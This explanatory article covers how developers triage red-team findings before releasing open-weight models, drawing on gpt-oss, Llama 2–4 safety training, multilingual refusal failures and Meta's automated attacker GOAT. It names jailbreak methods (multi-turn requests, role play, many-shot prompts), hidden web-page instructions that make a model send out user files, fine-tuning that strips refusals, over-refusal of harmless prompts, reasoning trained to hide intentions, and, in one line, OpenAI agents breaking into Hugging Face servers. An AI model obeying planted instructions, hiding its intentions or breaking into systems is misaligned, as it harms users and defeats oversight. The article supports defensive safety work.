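# Fixing red-team findings in AI models whose weights will be released openly

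## What an open release takes out of the developer's hands

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models from China. Before publishing such a model, a developer usually has people attack it deliberately (red-teaming) and records the failures they provoke, such as advice on committing a crime or a sexual image of a child. If the model ran only on the developer's own servers, the developer could deal with many of these failures by filtering inputs and outputs. It loses that option once anyone can download the model. Before release, the developer therefore has to fix each failure in the training data or parameters, accept it, or decide not to release the model.

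The stakes rise as open-weight models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advanced ones only several months behind the leading proprietary models. People often call these models "open source", but most of them aren't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that most developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Outsiders can therefore alter the finished model but not rebuild it from corrected data.

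### Weights and the training that sets them

A language model passes text through many layers of small processing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong, over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes rules into the model by hand, including the rule that it should decline to help build a bomb.

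In an open release, the developer publishes the model as a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of the two models the company released in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 GiB, and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller takes up 12.8 GiB, which fits on a memory stick, and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory.

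A model's weights are set in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but no settled way of answering people. Pretraining is the more expensive stage. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on one chip. In post-training, the developer shapes the base model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers, and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data, and later trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

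Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. After an open release, people other than the developer can do this too. For example, a law firm can fine-tune a downloaded model on contracts. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says customising a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Somebody who wants a model to stop refusing requests can therefore change the same weights with the same technique the developer used to teach it to refuse.

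Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers can build protections into either one. A filter that blocks harmful replies is a system-level safeguard, so it is separate from the weights, and the download need not include it.

### What testers bring back

A red-team finding is a failure that testers deliberately provoked and recorded. A useful record includes the prompts, the reply, the policy it breaks and roughly how often the failure recurs. A model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, so developers test many similar prompts and count the failures.

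OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss are an example of such counts, though they come from standing test sets rather than one team's discoveries. On the older of two sets of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe replies in the category of illicit but non-violent requests. On a newer set, with longer and less straightforward conversations, about 31% of its replies in the corresponding category broke policy (a score of 0.692). An automated grader judged the replies, and OpenAI designed the newer set to be hard, so the figure doesn't predict how the model will behave in everyday use, but it does show that a model with a perfect score on one test set can still fail often on another.

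OpenAI's closed models did no better in that category. On the same newer set, o4-mini failed on about 34% of prompts and GPT-4o on about 43%. But OpenAI served those two models inside its own system, which could block a model's failure before it reached the user.

### One finding, on a hosted and on a downloaded model

Suppose testers report that a model refuses to answer a direct question about how to run a fraud but does answer when the user spreads the request over several messages.

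The developer of a hosted model can act the same day. It can add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists revised system prompts among the remedies for an update that made the model flatter its users. The developer can also add a classifier, a second model that reads requests or replies and blocks any that match the fraud pattern. If people are already exploiting the gap, it can close their accounts. Anthropic did this after users used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

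The developer of a hosted model can also replace it. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the older version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on April 29. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and none of them had to install anything. Such swaps were routine. In *2nd May 2025* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison counted five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch.

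A hosted model is still not safe, because people can get round its safeguards with carefully built prompts. Customers can also override safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosted models offer, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But hosting gives the developer a chance to see these attacks and respond to them.

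If the developer has already published the weights when the fraud report comes in, it can't fix the problem with a new system prompt, because whoever runs a copy of the model writes its system prompt. Even a company that runs gpt-oss and wants to restrain its own customers can rely on the system prompt less than OpenAI can with o4-mini. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above user messages, but in a test where the user tried to talk the model out of a system instruction, gpt-oss-120b followed the instruction 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

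The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such tools can be very valuable to release, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. A fraudster will leave the classifier out, even though an honest business will run it.

The developer also has no account to close when someone uses the model for fraud. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its API, the channel by which other companies' software calls its models, so it has no users of the model to monitor. Cloud companies that host open models for paying customers can ban people's accounts, but someone with suitable hardware can avoid these companies by running the model themselves. NTIA describes this as a loss of both control and visibility. The developer cannot stop the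 fraud and will probably never hear of it.

The developer can retrain the model, publish the corrected weights and take down the old file, but every saved copy of the old file still works exactly as it did before. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. A business with a working product may put that off for months, and a fraudster is better off with the old version.

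Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. NTIA suggests that how well takedown requests work depends on the model's size, since people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres. But copies also spread by other routes. The French company Mistral AI published its own Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to receive a takedown request.

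Kimi 2.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Within a week, researchers at Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, had it producing dangerous material on weapons and attacks. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had replied promptly, it could only have trained the weakness out of a later version, and the copies of Kimi 2.6 already in circulation would still have had it.

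### Licences, usage policies and the "model card"

The developer's one remaining control after release is the terms under which it published the model, and these vary. gpt-oss comes under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model and sell services built on it, whereas Meta's Llama licence requires a service with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a paid licence, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b*. OpenAI's two-sentence *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss requires only that users comply with applicable law.

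Other licences restrict use and redistribution more tightly, but NTIA notes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. The developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person and go to court, and by then the fraud has happened. Licence terms can influence a company with a legal department and a reputation, but they don't change what the weights will produce for someone who ignores them.

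OpenAI called its gpt-oss documentation a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the models into many different systems and decide how to keep those systems safe. It also warned that some developers and businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models.

OpenAI knowingly left a weakness in its gpt-oss models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, because a model under such pressure can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. As a result, the reasoning can contain language that OpenAI's safety policies don't allow. In the model card, OpenAI tells developers who use the models not to show the reasoning to users without filtering or summarising it first, but those developers decide whether to follow that instruction.

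### What openness gives in return

Developers and users gain a lot in exchange for this loss of control. Outside researchers can examine a model's internals, which some safety research requires, and check the developer's claims about it. A clinic or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it for themselves. Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on closed ones had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models broaden defence and let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive,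 Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely. The Hugging Face case supports the companies' claim about defence but has little bearing on Amodei's point about developing safeguards.

### Three people a fix has to serve

Whether a fix made before release is good enough depends on who has the file.

Ordinary users run the model as published, without changing its weights. For them, retraining the model to fix the fraud finding can work as well as it would on a hosted model. The retraining has to remove the behaviour without making the model refuse a bank clerk who asks how a common fraud works. Tse and colleagues count people who copy published jailbreaks (prompts that others have devised to get past refusals) as ordinary users, so the fix has to cover more than the exact wording the testers used.

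A customiser fine-tunes the model for their own purpose, such as drafting letters to customers, and doesn't intend to weaken its safeguards. But Tse and colleagues warn that even training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken them. The customiser may not notice, because they will test how well the model drafts letters and not whether it still refuses to help with fraud. The developer's fix therefore has to survive unrelated training, or the customiser has to know to test the model again afterwards. Some customisers will make the model safer. OpenAI points out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

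An attacker can often remove a model's refusals with only a little fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues describe attackers ranging from a skilled developer with one machine and public tools to an organisation with money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's own developer. Few attackers are at the upper end of that range, but a single capable group can strip the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, including people with no technical skill. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They expect a practical defence, at most, to make the work sufficiently burdensome.

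## Sorting red-team findings before an open release

A testing team may hand over dozens of findings a few weeks before a planned release, and they won't all need the same remedy. Retraining can cure a model of insulting people, but it does much less about a model that has learned dangerous biology. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is fit for open release, so developers sort their findings by their own rules. Four questions, asked in order, settle most cases:

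1. Is the failure a behaviour, a capability or a defect in the training data?
2. Does it concern ordinary users, customisers or attackers?
3. How severe is the harm if somebody strips the safeguard?
4. Is there time to train again before release?

Based on the answers, the developer can choose one or more of five responses: retrain the model, remove data, ship an optional safeguard, accept and disclose the failure, or withhold the weights.

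### Behaviour, capability or bad data

A behaviour is something the model does but should not, such as writing a threatening letter on request. A capability is a task the model can perform or information it can provide, even if it normally refuses. A data defect is material in the training set that should not be there, even if it never appears in the model's replies.

A harmful reply may show only that the model is willing to answer, or also that it has a dangerous capability. To find out which, a developer can train a private copy of the model to comply with every request and then measure how good its answers are. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, adding a stage of training that rewarded the model for answering unsafe prompts. The gpt-oss model card reports how often the released model refuses harmful requests separately from what the compliant copy could do in biology and cybersecurity. If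 the compliant copy gives vague or wrong answers, better refusals may be enough. If it gives expert help, the dangerous capability is in the weights, and anyone who removes the refusals will have access to it.

The distinction also determines whether removing data will help. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give a model lasting protection, but that filtering doesn't do this for niche scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They leave open whether it works for hacking, where the knowledge an attacker needs is hard to separate from what a defender needs.

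A model can also be capable of something it never memorised. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Testers should therefore record whether the model had documents or a web browser when it failed.

### Users, severity and time

How durable a fix has to be depends on the kind of user. Users who customise the model are easy to overlook. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the accidental damage that fine-tuning does to safeguards.

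It helps to sort findings by who gets hurt, because the person running the model has every reason to keep a safeguard that protects them but may want to disable one that protects somebody else. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar division. It describes filters and other add-ons as trivial to disable but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that other companies can build into their products.

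The developer should judge the severity of each finding as if someone had already removed the safeguard. A bigot gains little from removing a model's refusals, since he can write insults without help, but someone who removes them from a model with expert knowledge of pathogens might gain a great deal.

How long a fix takes depends on which stage of training it changes. Another round of fine-tuning may fit into the schedule, but another pretraining run usually won't. Meta's model card *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* reports 5 million hours of pretraining on H100 chips for a model released in April 2025, more than twice the figure for gpt-oss-120b. Red teams mostly test finished models, so a finding that calls for cleaner pretraining data tends to arrive after pretraining is over. Casper and colleagues similarly note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that a filter has failed,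 and may then have to start again.

### The five outcomes

| Outcome | Findings it suits | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | A harmful behaviour, with time for more fine-tuning | Ordinary users, and customisers if the fix survives their own training |
| Remove data | A dangerous field of knowledge, or material that should never have been in the training set | All users and the public, but only once the developer has trained a model without the data |
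| Ship an optional safeguard | A failure that hurts the person or business running the model | Whoever switches it on |
| Accept and disclose | A mild failure, or a moderate one that the developer cannot fix in time | Whoever reads the warning and acts on it |
| Withhold | Severe harm that no available fix would stop an attacker from causing | The public, until somebody else releases a comparable model |

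A developer will often combine these. It might retrain the model, then disclose any failures that remain. Disclosure has some official backing. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

A developer can withhold the weights temporarily by first offering the model on its own servers, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights later. Withholding gives incomplete protection because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

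### Problems that researchers have not solved

Several of these outcomes depend on techniques that don't yet work reliably. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups. They leave out ordinary safety fine-tuning and content filters, which developers of hosted models use too.

Researchers do not know which kinds of harm filtering training data can prevent, how to filter it well across many languages and media, or when a model will work out something dangerous from harmless material. Even if a filter removed every hazardous document, the model might still infer dangerous information from what remained.

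Another three problems concern training methods. Developers want to permanently remove knowledge from a finished model, plant false beliefs about hazardous procedures without damaging the model's other knowledge, and stop a model from using harmful information that it looks up. Casper and colleagues found no reliable method for any of these. Developers therefore can't count on unlearning, the removal of knowledge after training, as a quick substitute for pretraining the model again.

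Four of the problems concern testing: building common benchmarks, choosing which modifications a worst-case test should include, finding which attacks and defences matter most, and checking the thousands of altered models already in circulation. A good test result can also be hard to interpret. A model might withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues note that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

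Staged release raises three more open questions. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but it is unclear how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part or whether users would accept the delay. It is also unclear whether locking a model to particular hardware, or encrypting it, would be practical at this scale. The final three questions are about finding ways to trace models after release: to make watermarks that survive modification, to work out which model descends from which, and to prove how a developer trained a model.

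The UK institute's safeguards researchers consider two techniques among the most important: curating the training data, which lowers the risk, and auditing with full access to the weights, which measures it. The institute calls its ratings best guesses and says future research could change them.

### An invented example with four findings

In this invented case, a developer plans to publish a model that converses, browses the web and generates images. Eight weeks before release, its red team reports four findings.

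A model writes ethnic insults in a language with few speakers online, though it declines the same requests in English. This is a behaviour that mainly concerns ordinary users, and the harm is real but limited. The developer has time, so it fine-tunes the model further.

There is good evidence that training can make a model respond more safely to harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built training data by replacing the harmful words in a prompt with blanks, translating the rest, and filling the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. After two stages of training on such data, Llama-3.1-8B's violation rate on a multilingual test of harmful requests fell from 15.9% to 2.0%. Across the models they trained, the improvement was almost as large in languages absent from the training data as in those it included.

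But the training also lowered Llama's score on a set of school maths problems from 84.0% to 68.5%, and raised its refusals on a separate test of supposedly harmless prompts from 4.6% to 24.8%. The refusal figure probably overstates the damage, because an automated judge considered about a fifth of those prompts harmful. The drop in maths is harder to discount, and the developer would have to check for similar losses before accepting the fix.

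Researchers disagree about why refusals fail in low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in lower-resource languages but often fail to refuse the harmful ones. The evidence for weak connections is correlational, whereas the second study improved safety by using the distinction it found. However, its intervention does not change the weights, so a developer releasing them openly would have to build it into them or ship it as an optional extra.

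Removing insults from the pretraining data would probably be the wrong fix. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxicity but also less able to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that more toxic pretraining data made toxicity easier to remove afterwards. That result may not carry over to a large open release, because the study used small models with about a billion parameters and one of its removal methods is applied only while the model is running.

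If the retraining fails, the developer could accept and disclose the weakness. Meta does something similar for languages in Llama 4. Pretraining covered 200 languages, but Meta supports only 12 and makes developers who use the model in the others responsible for doing so safely.

**Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen** After several rephrasings of a request, the model gives advice about a dangerous pathogen that an outside biologist judges accurate and useful. Refusal training would help with ordinary users, but attackers could remove it from the released weights, and the possible harm is mass death. The developer therefore trains a copy of the model to comply with such requests. The copy gives the same help readily and crosses the capability threshold at which the company has promised not to publish a model.

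The developer withholds the weights and plans to filter the relevant biology out of the next model's pretraining data, though the filter may not work. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks, but also one that found it ineffective in gpt-oss. They suspect that the results depend on the details of the filter.

**Obedience to a hidden instruction.** While summarising a web page, the model follows concealed instructions to send the user's files elsewhere. This is a behaviour that harms the user. The developer retrains the model to give web content less authority than the user's instructions, and ships a scanner that looks for planted instructions.

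The developer should test this exact situation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, with the output of tools, such as a browser, last. But OpenAI's published tests of that ranking put the hostile instruction in a user's message. When an application's developer forbade a phrase and the user tried to extract it, gpt-oss-120b withheld it 91% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 66%. These results don't measure how the models respond to an instruction hidden on a web page. The hypothetical developer also publishes its model's remaining failure rate, so that businesses can decide whether to let the model handle files.

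**Illegal images in the training set.** A reviewer investigating a suspicious picture finds child abuse images in the image generator's training data. This is a data defect, and the developer must deal with it whether or not the model can reproduce such images. Deleting the images from the dataset does not change the trained weights, so the developer must also withhold the image generator and train a new one on the cleaned data. The developer could release the conversational part sooner only if that part was trained separately and the pathogen finding did not already rule out its release.

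### The same findings in a hosted product

If the developer ran the model on its own servers, it could filter out the insults that day and retrain the model at the next update. It could scan every web page before the model read it, without relying on customers to install anything. For the pathogen finding, it might block most biology requests of that kind, give vetted researchers access, and watch for attempts to bypass the block.

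Hosting therefore changes the answers about severity and time. Customers can't delete a safeguard on somebody else's server, and a temporary measure can work while the developer prepares a better one. The illegal images are the exception, because the developer can switch off image generation at once but still has to clean the dataset and replace the model trained on it.

### Common errors

Developers sometimes mark a finding as fixed after changing only the system prompt. Meta reports that a system prompt can reduce Llama 4's false refusals, which is useful advice for businesses building on the model. But measuring false refusals with the developer's prompt in place doesn't show how the model behaves without it. The finding should stay open until the model passes without the prompt.

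Some of Meta's safety tests for Llama 4 covered the model together with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and replies. Those tests help assess a product that uses both, but a harmful request that Llama Guard blocked may still work on Llama 4 alone.

A refusal does not prove that a model lacks a capability. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 on questions about biological threats, it used jailbreaks to get past the other models' refusals. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would have underestimated the other models' capabilities.

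Developers can also close a finding too early if they test it in only one language. On the harmful requests that Neuwinger and colleagues used, Olmo-3.1-32B never gave an unsafe answer to the original English prompts but did so 13.7% of the time, on average, when they were translated. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, giving unsafe answers to 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations. Testing only one wording can also miss failures. In one of their test sets, trying a single choice of harmful terms in each prompt template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

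## Retraining on findings: Meta from Llama 2 to Llama 4 and after

To retrain a model on its failures, a developer must turn them into examples the model can learn from. Meta described this work in unusual detail for Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models released in July 2023. Those models are long out of date, but developers still use the method, including Microsoft for its small Phi models. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), also gives before-and-after figures that the company's recent releases mostly lack.

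### One turn of the loop

One of Meta's examples is a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of Llama 2 wrote the email, in which a stranded traveller claims to have lost everything in a robbery. A later version refused. To get from one to the other, Meta repeated a cycle:

1. Testers write prompts that they expect to make the model misbehave.
2. People label the model's replies, write safer ones, or choose the safest of several.
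3. Meta retrains the model on those replies and choices.
4. Testers attack the new version, and their findings go into the next round.

The people writing attacks worked from two lists. One covered subjects: crime, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice, such as on medicine or money. The other covered ways of asking, including role play, false premises, misspellings, metaphor and languages other than English. Meta needed both because a model that refuses a plain request for a scam email may still write one if the request is framed as a scene in a play.

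Meta also told the writers that a good reply should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks of the request, and then add useful information if possible. Meta revised this guidance as testers found new risks.

### Learning from written replies, then from comparisons

Llama 2's safety training began with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to give replies like the ones people wrote for the same prompts. Meta stopped collecting these written replies after only a few thousand. By then, the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than those of the average annotator (a person paid to write or label training data).

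From then on, annotators mostly judged replies instead of writing them. An annotator would write an attack, read several of the model's replies and pick the safest. Each choice produced a preference pair, a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. Meta used these pairs to train a safety reward model, a separate model that scores a reply to a given prompt. The reward model could score far more replies than people had time to read.

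If Meta had rewarded safety alone, the model could have earned high scores by refusing everything, so Meta also trained a separate reward model for helpfulness. It used the safety score if the prompt came from the set written to provoke unsafe replies, or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

Meta used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several replies to a prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring one. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Both methods reuse the testers' prompts, so one attack can produce many training examples.

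Meta also tested how much safety data the model needed. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model, using anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. This suggests that a developer with plenty of ordinary training data can fix many findings without making the model generally less useful. However, Meta scored the replies with its own reward models, so the experiment could not reveal kinds of failure that those models missed.

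### Moving a system prompt into the weights

Meta used context distillation to train some of a system prompt's effect into the weights, where a user can't simply delete it.

Meta put an instruction in front of an attack prompt, for example telling the model that it was a safe and responsible assistant. This usually made the model's reply safer. Meta then fine-tuned the model on the attack prompt and the safer reply, leaving the instruction out. Afterward, the model tended to answer as if the instruction were still there.

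Answer templates for specific types of risk raised safety scores more than a general instruction to be responsible. Meta could write a template for each type because annotators had labelled every attack by risk. The template for disinformation told the model to refute the false claim, give evidence and point the user to other sources.

Context distillation could also make replies worse. When Meta applied it to harmless prompts, the model refused more of them. When the model already answered an attack well, the instruction could make it give vague, generic warnings instead. Meta therefore used the technique only on attacks, and kept the new reply only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

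These replies are hard to judge, as Meta's own example shows. A user asks for a silly guide to convincing someone that the moon landing was fake. With either kind of instruction, the model declines and talks about misinformation. Meta presents the more specific reply as an improvement, but a reader who took the request as a joke could call both replies false refusals.

### What more than 350 testers found

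More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2 for Meta. They included employees, contractors and outside vendors, some of them specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. After each conversation, the tester recorded the type of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale.

Testers found that the earliest versions often gave unsafe answers without indicating any problem. Slightly later versions called the request inappropriate but answered it anyway. Meta reported that the latest versions no longer did this. Testers could also overcome the early models' reluctance by asking for a song or story, or by phrasing the request in positive, empowering language.

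Meta tracked progress by counting how many prompts each tester wrote per hour that produced a violating reply. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, or from one successful attack about every 33 minutes to one about every two and a quarter hours.

That is a large improvement, and memorising old attacks can't fully account for it, because the rate counts newly written ones. But the rate also depends on the testers, and a tired or less inventive group would find fewer failures in the same model. Even at 0.45 an hour per tester, a hundred testers working an eight-hour day would find about 360 prompts that still worked.

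Meta also tested each new candidate version on prompts that had succeeded against earlier ones, and on average it rejected 90% of them. Meta had trained on data from the red-team exercises, so this figure partly measures how well the model learned from examples it had seen. The new versions failed to reject the other 10%, so adding a finding to the training data is not enough reason to close it.

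Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 targeted only replies in English, even when the prompts were in other languages, and Meta described the model's performance outside English as fragile. Testers also checked whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, but gave no numbers.

Meta also published the base versions of Llama 2, without this safety training. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic language about social groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta had left toxic text in the pretraining data partly so that developers could build better hate-speech detectors. It warned developers to add protections before deploying a base model. A person who wanted a Llama 2 model without refusals could download one, so the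 chat model's fixes protected people who chose that version but did little to limit what others could do with Llama 2.

### Teaching the model what not to refuse

Retraining on attacks can teach a model to react to alarming words instead of harmful requests. Meta measured this in Llama 2 with 210 borderline prompts, which looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". The model refused these prompts much more often than ordinary ones, and could do so because of a single word such as "bomb". On Meta's ordinary helpfulness tests, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of prompts, even when trained on all the safety data. Those tests alone would have made the problem look negligible.

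A model can also have a low violation rate and still be unhelpful. Falcon, another open-weight model that Meta tested, had a violation rate of around 4%, similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. But Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, so it had fewer chances to break the rules and was less useful. Raters gave it a much lower average score.

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta used borderline prompts in training as well as in tests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company collected harmless prompts that closely resembled its attacks and trained the model to answer them helpfully. For example, a developer might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house with a question from someone who has lost their own key. If both prompts mention picking a lock, the model can't use the word "lock" to decide whether to refuse, so it has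 to learn from the rest of the request.

Meta then adjusted the proportions of attacks, borderline prompts and ordinary data, tracking the violation rate and the false refusal rate together. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at telling attacks from borderline prompts, so it got a better balance between the two rates. A developer releasing several sizes therefore can't assume that a mixture that works for one will work for the others.

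Meta also switched from PPO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. The pairs included both attacks and borderline prompts. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, each using new data, some of it from the latest models.

Meta also fixed a weakness that came with Llama 3's ability to read long documents. An attacker could fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model would tend to follow the pattern. Meta fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained such examples but ended in a safe reply. This addressed the method of attack, whatever the harmful subject, and Meta reported that it largely neutralised the attack even with 256 examples in the prompt.

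### Whether Llama 3 helped people carry out attacks

Violation rates don't show whether a forbidden answer would help anyone cause harm. For the most serious risks, Meta ran uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

The cyber study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. They first tried a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family. Meta found that neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

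All the volunteers did the challenge without Llama first, so practice could have improved their later results and made the model look more useful than it was. That makes the lack of a significant gain more convincing. But each group had only 31 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In the chemical and biological study, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some pairs had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Participants in one condition had only the internet, while those in the other also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of relevant scientific papers, and tools for running code. Specialists scored each stage of the plans, from acquiring an agent to delivering it, for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success.

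Meta found no significant uplift overall or when it analysed the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 was unlikely to increase the risk of such attacks. The study was more realistic than a set of exam questions because participants had to use the model's answers in a plan. But a determined group could spend much longer than six hours, and writing a plan is only an early step towards building a working weapon. The study also did not cover versions fine-tuned on specialist material.

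Meta's other cyber results for Llama 3 were less reassuring. Meta found that the model could automate "moderately persuasive" phishing conversations and complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time. Its researchers expected everyone who deployed the model to add guardrails. Transformer, an AI news publication, quoted these results in a critical commentary, *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, and called that expectation wishful thinking. The criticism is fair as far as attackers are concerned.

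### Llama 4: more automation and fewer published results

Meta had automated more of its testing by April 2025, when it released Llama 4. Its launch post describes GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), a system in which one language model plays an attacker in conversation with the model being tested. Meta wanted GOAT to imitate attackers of medium skill and cover known types of risk, so that human specialists could look for new ones.

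*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), by Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta, explains how GOAT works. They gave an attacking model a harmful goal and descriptions of seven known techniques. After each reply from the target model, the attacking model assessed the conversation, chose one or more techniques, and wrote its next message. This let it change its approach when the target refused, which a fixed list of test prompts cannot do.

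In tests, GOAT got a harmful reply in at least one of ten attempts for 97% of the goals it pursued against Llama 3.1, and for 88% against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Ten attempts per goal would be a lot for one person, but they are easy to automate. A developer can use these conversations as training data. The results also show that many weaknesses remained in Llama 3.1 after Meta's retraining.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 describes safety work both before and after pretraining. The company filtered the pretraining data, partly as a first step against child-safety risks. It then fine-tuned the model on human-written and synthetic examples, including borderline prompts to reduce false refusals. Its tests of the most serious risks covered chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, Meta examined whether the model could automate an attack or find and exploit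 vulnerabilities, and concluded that it didn't plausibly enable a catastrophic outcome.

The card and the launch post give few results that an outsider could check. Neither gives an overall violation rate or false refusal rate, the size of the red team, or the number of failures before and after retraining. Meta did report that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. That figure shows the model became more willing to discuss politics, but not whether it became better at refusing to help with crimes. Meta also gave its conclusions on weapons without the scores behind them, and reported no test on a copy of the model that it had fine-tuned to misbehave.

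Outsiders can trace the effect of several rounds of retraining on Llama 2, but for Llama 4 they have to rely mostly on Meta's description of the process. Meta may well have had good results it chose not to publish.

### A framework for deciding, and a closed model

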